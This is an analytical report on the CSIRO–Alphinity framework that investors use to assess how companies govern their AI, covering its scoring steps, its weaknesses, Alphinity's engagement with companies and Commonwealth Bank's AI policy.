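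The second input is how many of nine environmental and social topics the use affects. The analyst marks each topic as positive, negative, both or not affected. The impact is high if eight or nine topics are affected, medium if four to seven are, and low if three or fewer are. Credit scoring has a medium impact because it affects six topics: carbon emissions, diversity and inclusion, human rights, labour management, customers and community, and data privacy.

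The third input is scope, meaning whether the effects could stay within an industry or spread through the economy. Credit scoring counts as systemic, because widespread failures could threaten the financial system. The spreadsheet combines the inputs like this:

Materiality score = (w₁ × regulatory risk) + (w₂ × impact) + (w₃ × scope)

All three weights are 1. A score of 2 or more is high, a score from 1 up to 2 is medium, and anything lower is low. Lee and colleagues don't state in their text how many points each input level is worth, so readers can't calculate credit scoring's final rating from the formula alone.

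The count of topics is the weakest part. It treats benefits and harms alike, so a use that helped eight topics would have the same high impact as one that damaged eight. Fraud detection, which the team marked as purely positive for human rights, customers and privacy, is rated medium, the same as credit scoring. The count also doesn't reflect severity, so a slight rise in emissions counts as much as systematic discrimination against borrowers. And it does little to separate the 27 uses, with four rated high, 23 medium and none low.

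Counting both benefits and harms is defensible if the aim is only to decide where to look more closely. The designers let users change the thresholds and override the final rating. An analyst who thinks credit scoring deserves more attention can raise its rating, but two investors may then rate the same use differently.

### Step 2: ten governance indicators

The second step measures AI governance maturity, meaning how far a company has put in place board oversight, policy, working controls and reporting for its AI. A company gets one point for each "yes" on the ten indicators. A total of 0–3 is weak, 4–7 moderate and 8–10 strong. The last column shows the answers for an unnamed Australian consumer company that CSIRO uses as a worked example.

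| Category | Indicator | What earns the point | Example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 1. Board accountability | Explicit responsibility at board level and structured reports at least once a year | Yes |
| Board oversight | 2. Board capability | At least one director with strong technology experience | Yes |
| Commitment | 3. Public policy | A published responsible AI policy in line with recognised standards | No |
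| Commitment | 4. Sensitive uses | Policy rules and extra approval for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition | Yes |
| Commitment | 5. Targets | Clear targets, such as the percentage of staff trained | No |
| Implementation | 6. Dedicated responsibility | A person or function that oversees responsible AI | Yes |
| Implementation | 7. Employee awareness | A staff programme on AI and its ethical and ESG issues | No |
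| Implementation | 8. System integration | A policy built into processes such as risk management and procurement | Yes |
| Implementation | 9. AI incidents | Internal tracking and reporting of incidents | No |
| Metrics | 10. Metrics | Published measures linked to the policy | No |
| Total | | | 5 out of 10: moderate |

The company uses AI in its supply chain and is exploring it for marketing and customer service. The investor reads public documents and identifies these as two uses of medium materiality, then talks to the company's investor relations staff to complete the governance score. The company's internal policy bans high-risk uses such as facial recognition for surveillance in its stores, which earns it the point for sensitive uses. It misses the point for a public policy because it hasn't published the document.

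Equal weights make the total easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A company could earn all five points for board oversight and commitment but none for implementation. It would score the same as the example company, which has put someone in charge and built its policy into its processes. Yes-or-no answers also don't measure quality, so a short training programme and a thorough one can earn the same point.

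The indicators also overlap. Besides the public policy indicator, those for sensitive uses, targets, system integration and metrics all refer to a policy or a similar commitment, so a company without one could lose five points for a single gap.

Only two of the ten indicators require companies to publish something. A company that manages AI well but publishes nothing could score 8, which is strong, if it answered the investor's questions privately. Disclosure counts for much more in the third step.

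### Step 3: questions on the eight principles

CSIRO recommends the third step for companies that invest heavily in AI and have material uses for it. It has one lead question for each ethics principle, with 42 more detailed questions below them. Analysts can filter these by type of AI system, by ESG topic, or by whether the company develops AI or buys it. Choosing carbon emissions, for example, leaves three questions about environmental impact and one about suppliers. For high-risk AI, 17 mandatory questions and five optional ones remain.

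An analyst assessing a bank's credit model would ask how the bank guards against racial or gender bias in its data, and how customers can complain about a decision. The suggested metrics include the number of complaints and the time taken to resolve them. This is a real improvement on asking whether the model is fair, because the analyst knows what evidence to request. But Lee and colleagues don't tie the metrics to particular scores, so the analyst still has to decide how many complaints are too many. (They give the number of metrics as 42 in one place and 43 in another. CSIRO gives 43.)

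Each detailed question gets a score from 0 to 5. A company scores 0 if it provides no evidence, 1 for minimal information, 2 to 4 for a moderate level of disclosure, and 5 if the investor needs nothing more. The average then suggests a level for each principle:

| Average score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Unacceptable |
| 1.5 to below 3 | Weak |
| 3 to below 4.5 | Moderate |
| 4.5 or above | Strong |

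An average can hide a serious gap. A company that scores 5, 4, 3 and 0 averages 3, which is moderate, even though it provided no evidence on one question.

A bigger problem is that the scale largely measures how much a company tells investors. The example company gets a "weak" for privacy and security, although CSIRO describes its policies and processes as appropriate, because there is little evidence of regular audits and little information about its compliance with privacy laws. It would get the same score whether it skipped the audits or just didn't report them.

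CSIRO answers that the tool is meant to change what companies disclose. It expected few companies to meet every requirement at first, and hoped investors would use the measures to press for better disclosure over time. The worked example fits this aim, because it ends with requests to the company instead of a decision to buy or sell. The investor asks the company to publish its policy, assess the social impact of its AI, train its staff, and disclose more about privacy audits and legal compliance. The scores help investors draw up such requests, but they are a poor way to compare the safety of two companies' AI systems.

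### Reception

Lee and colleagues counted coverage in 23 media outlets within 24 hours of the launch. In the first week, more than 1,000 people downloaded the report and about 100 downloaded the toolkit. The team promoted the framework at a large investor conference in early May, and several investment companies held follow-up meetings with the researchers.

The tenfold difference in downloads may be partly due to the website. CSIRO's launch release called the toolkit open-source, but its download page, *RAI ESG Report*, requires visitors to fill in a contact form to get the templates. The researchers wanted these details so they could contact users for later research, starting with a planned survey of people who had downloaded the framework and toolkit.

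Brookes reported hopes that the framework would become standard practice. The download figures can't show how close it came, because they don't include how many people then used it to assess a company.

### Alphinity's meetings with companies

Alphinity continued to use the framework with companies whose shares it owned or might buy. In the year after the launch, it held 15 more meetings guided by the framework, according to its one-year review. It shared the framework with at least 12 companies, including Netflix, Wesfarmers and the French electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric.

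Alphinity's most common request was for a published AI policy, which it recommended or encouraged at six of the companies in the review: Schneider, the Spanish bank CaixaBank, the gambling machine maker Aristocrat Leisure, the health insurer Medibank, and the medical technology companies Intuitive Surgical and Thermo Fisher. Some of them already had working governance. At Aristocrat, a central group regularly reviewed uses of AI, and the board received updates at least twice a year, more often than the framework requires.

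Medibank, which holds sensitive data on millions of Australians and had a major data breach in 2022, used the framework to benchmark its own practices. It has set up a working group that checks each use of AI for risks to customers, data and the company's reputation before it goes ahead. In its *2025 Responsible Investment Report*, published in May 2026, Alphinity counts this group as a milestone that addressed its main feedback. However, Medibank was still only considering whether to publish a policy, as it had been at the one-year review.

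Progress on detailed disclosure was also slow. In the review, Alphinity said reporting on the third step's metrics was still at an early stage. It wanted companies to publish figures such as the number of AI incidents, the energy their AI used, and the number and results of AI audits. A year is a short time for a company to start collecting new data, but disclosure was the tool's main purpose.

The research also influenced how Alphinity voted its shares. In 2024 Alphinity supported a shareholder resolution for Alphabet, Google's parent company, to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, but opposed a similar one at Microsoft. It explained that it had met Microsoft during the 2023 research and was comfortable with the company's governance, and that Microsoft had since published a report on responsible AI.

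### Commonwealth Bank's policy

In 2023 Alphinity suggested that Commonwealth Bank publish its responsible AI policy, and the bank later did so. Alphinity's one-year review dates the publication to 2023, but its annual report for 2024 dates it to 2024. In April 2024 CSIRO described the policy as recently published, which would fit either late 2023 or early 2024.

The bank may well have published the policy without Alphinity's suggestion. It was one of six organisations that had worked with the government since 2019 to test the national ethics principles, according to Business Chief's *CBA is testing the federal government's AI ethics principles*. In November 2023 it ranked joint first for responsible AI leadership in an index of 50 large banks (Commonwealth Bank, 2023). The bank promoted this ranking, so it had its own reasons to publish a policy. Alphinity acknowledged in its 2024 report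 that it is one of many stakeholders and sometimes can't say whether its engagement led to an outcome.

In early 2025, Commonwealth Bank's *Approach to Artificial Intelligence* listed six principles, including "Reliability and Safety" and "Human, social and environmental well-being". By mid-2026, the bank had changed these two to "Reliability and Security" and "Environmental and Social". Either version could earn the same single point for a public policy, so the change wouldn't affect the framework's governance score.

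In February 2026 Commonwealth Bank became the first in Australia to publish a report on how it develops and manages AI across the organisation, according to its *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026). It had also set up a dedicated AI risk committee, and its board holds the chief executive and executive team directly accountable for AI risks, according to iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance*. Investors can learn much more from these details than from six short principles.

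### Extension to the AI value chain

In 2025 Alphinity extended the framework to the AI value chain, which includes the chip factories, data centres and cloud services that AI depends on. It had concluded that these were becoming major sources of environmental and social risk. It also found in its meetings that many companies still weren't considering AI risks at their suppliers, much as in the interviews two years earlier.

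To prepare the extension, Alphinity held 23 additional company meetings and went on a research trip to Korea, Taiwan and China. It also studied the emissions, electricity demand and renewable energy commitments of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. The new part of the framework covers three stages:

- Chips and other hardware: water and energy use in manufacturing, workers' health and safety, conflict minerals and human rights.
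- Data centres: electricity use, water for cooling, and effects on the power grid.
- Cloud and AI services: the energy that models use, data privacy and cyber security.

Alphinity also added a governance indicator for whether a company applies its responsible AI commitments to procurement and its supply chain. This is the first indicator dedicated to the procurement gap. Alphinity doesn't explain whether the governance score is now out of 11 or whether the bands have changed. In the third step, it added an indicator for the environmental impact of AI across the value chain.

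The report's chapter on digital technology gives examples of how Alphinity used the framework but no company scores. Alphinity discussed water use with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and visited the Chinese technology company Tencent to learn about its data centres and AI ethics. It also supported a shareholder resolution for stronger board oversight of human rights risks from Amazon's AI. In the same year, it voted against a resolution for Amazon to report on how data centres affected its climate commitments, because it thought the company's existing disclosures were already excellent.

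Responsible AI is one of more than 40 ESG topics in Alphinity's wider process. The framework's results feed into the rating for that topic, and analysts consider all the material topics when they give a company an overall ESG risk level from 1 (low) to 4 (avoid). Meta, the owner of Facebook, is at level 3, and responsible AI is one of seven issues that Alphinity lists for it. Alphinity responds by monitoring the company more closely and managing the size of its holding. The overall level doesn't show how Meta performed on the governance indicators or how much its AI contributed to the rating.
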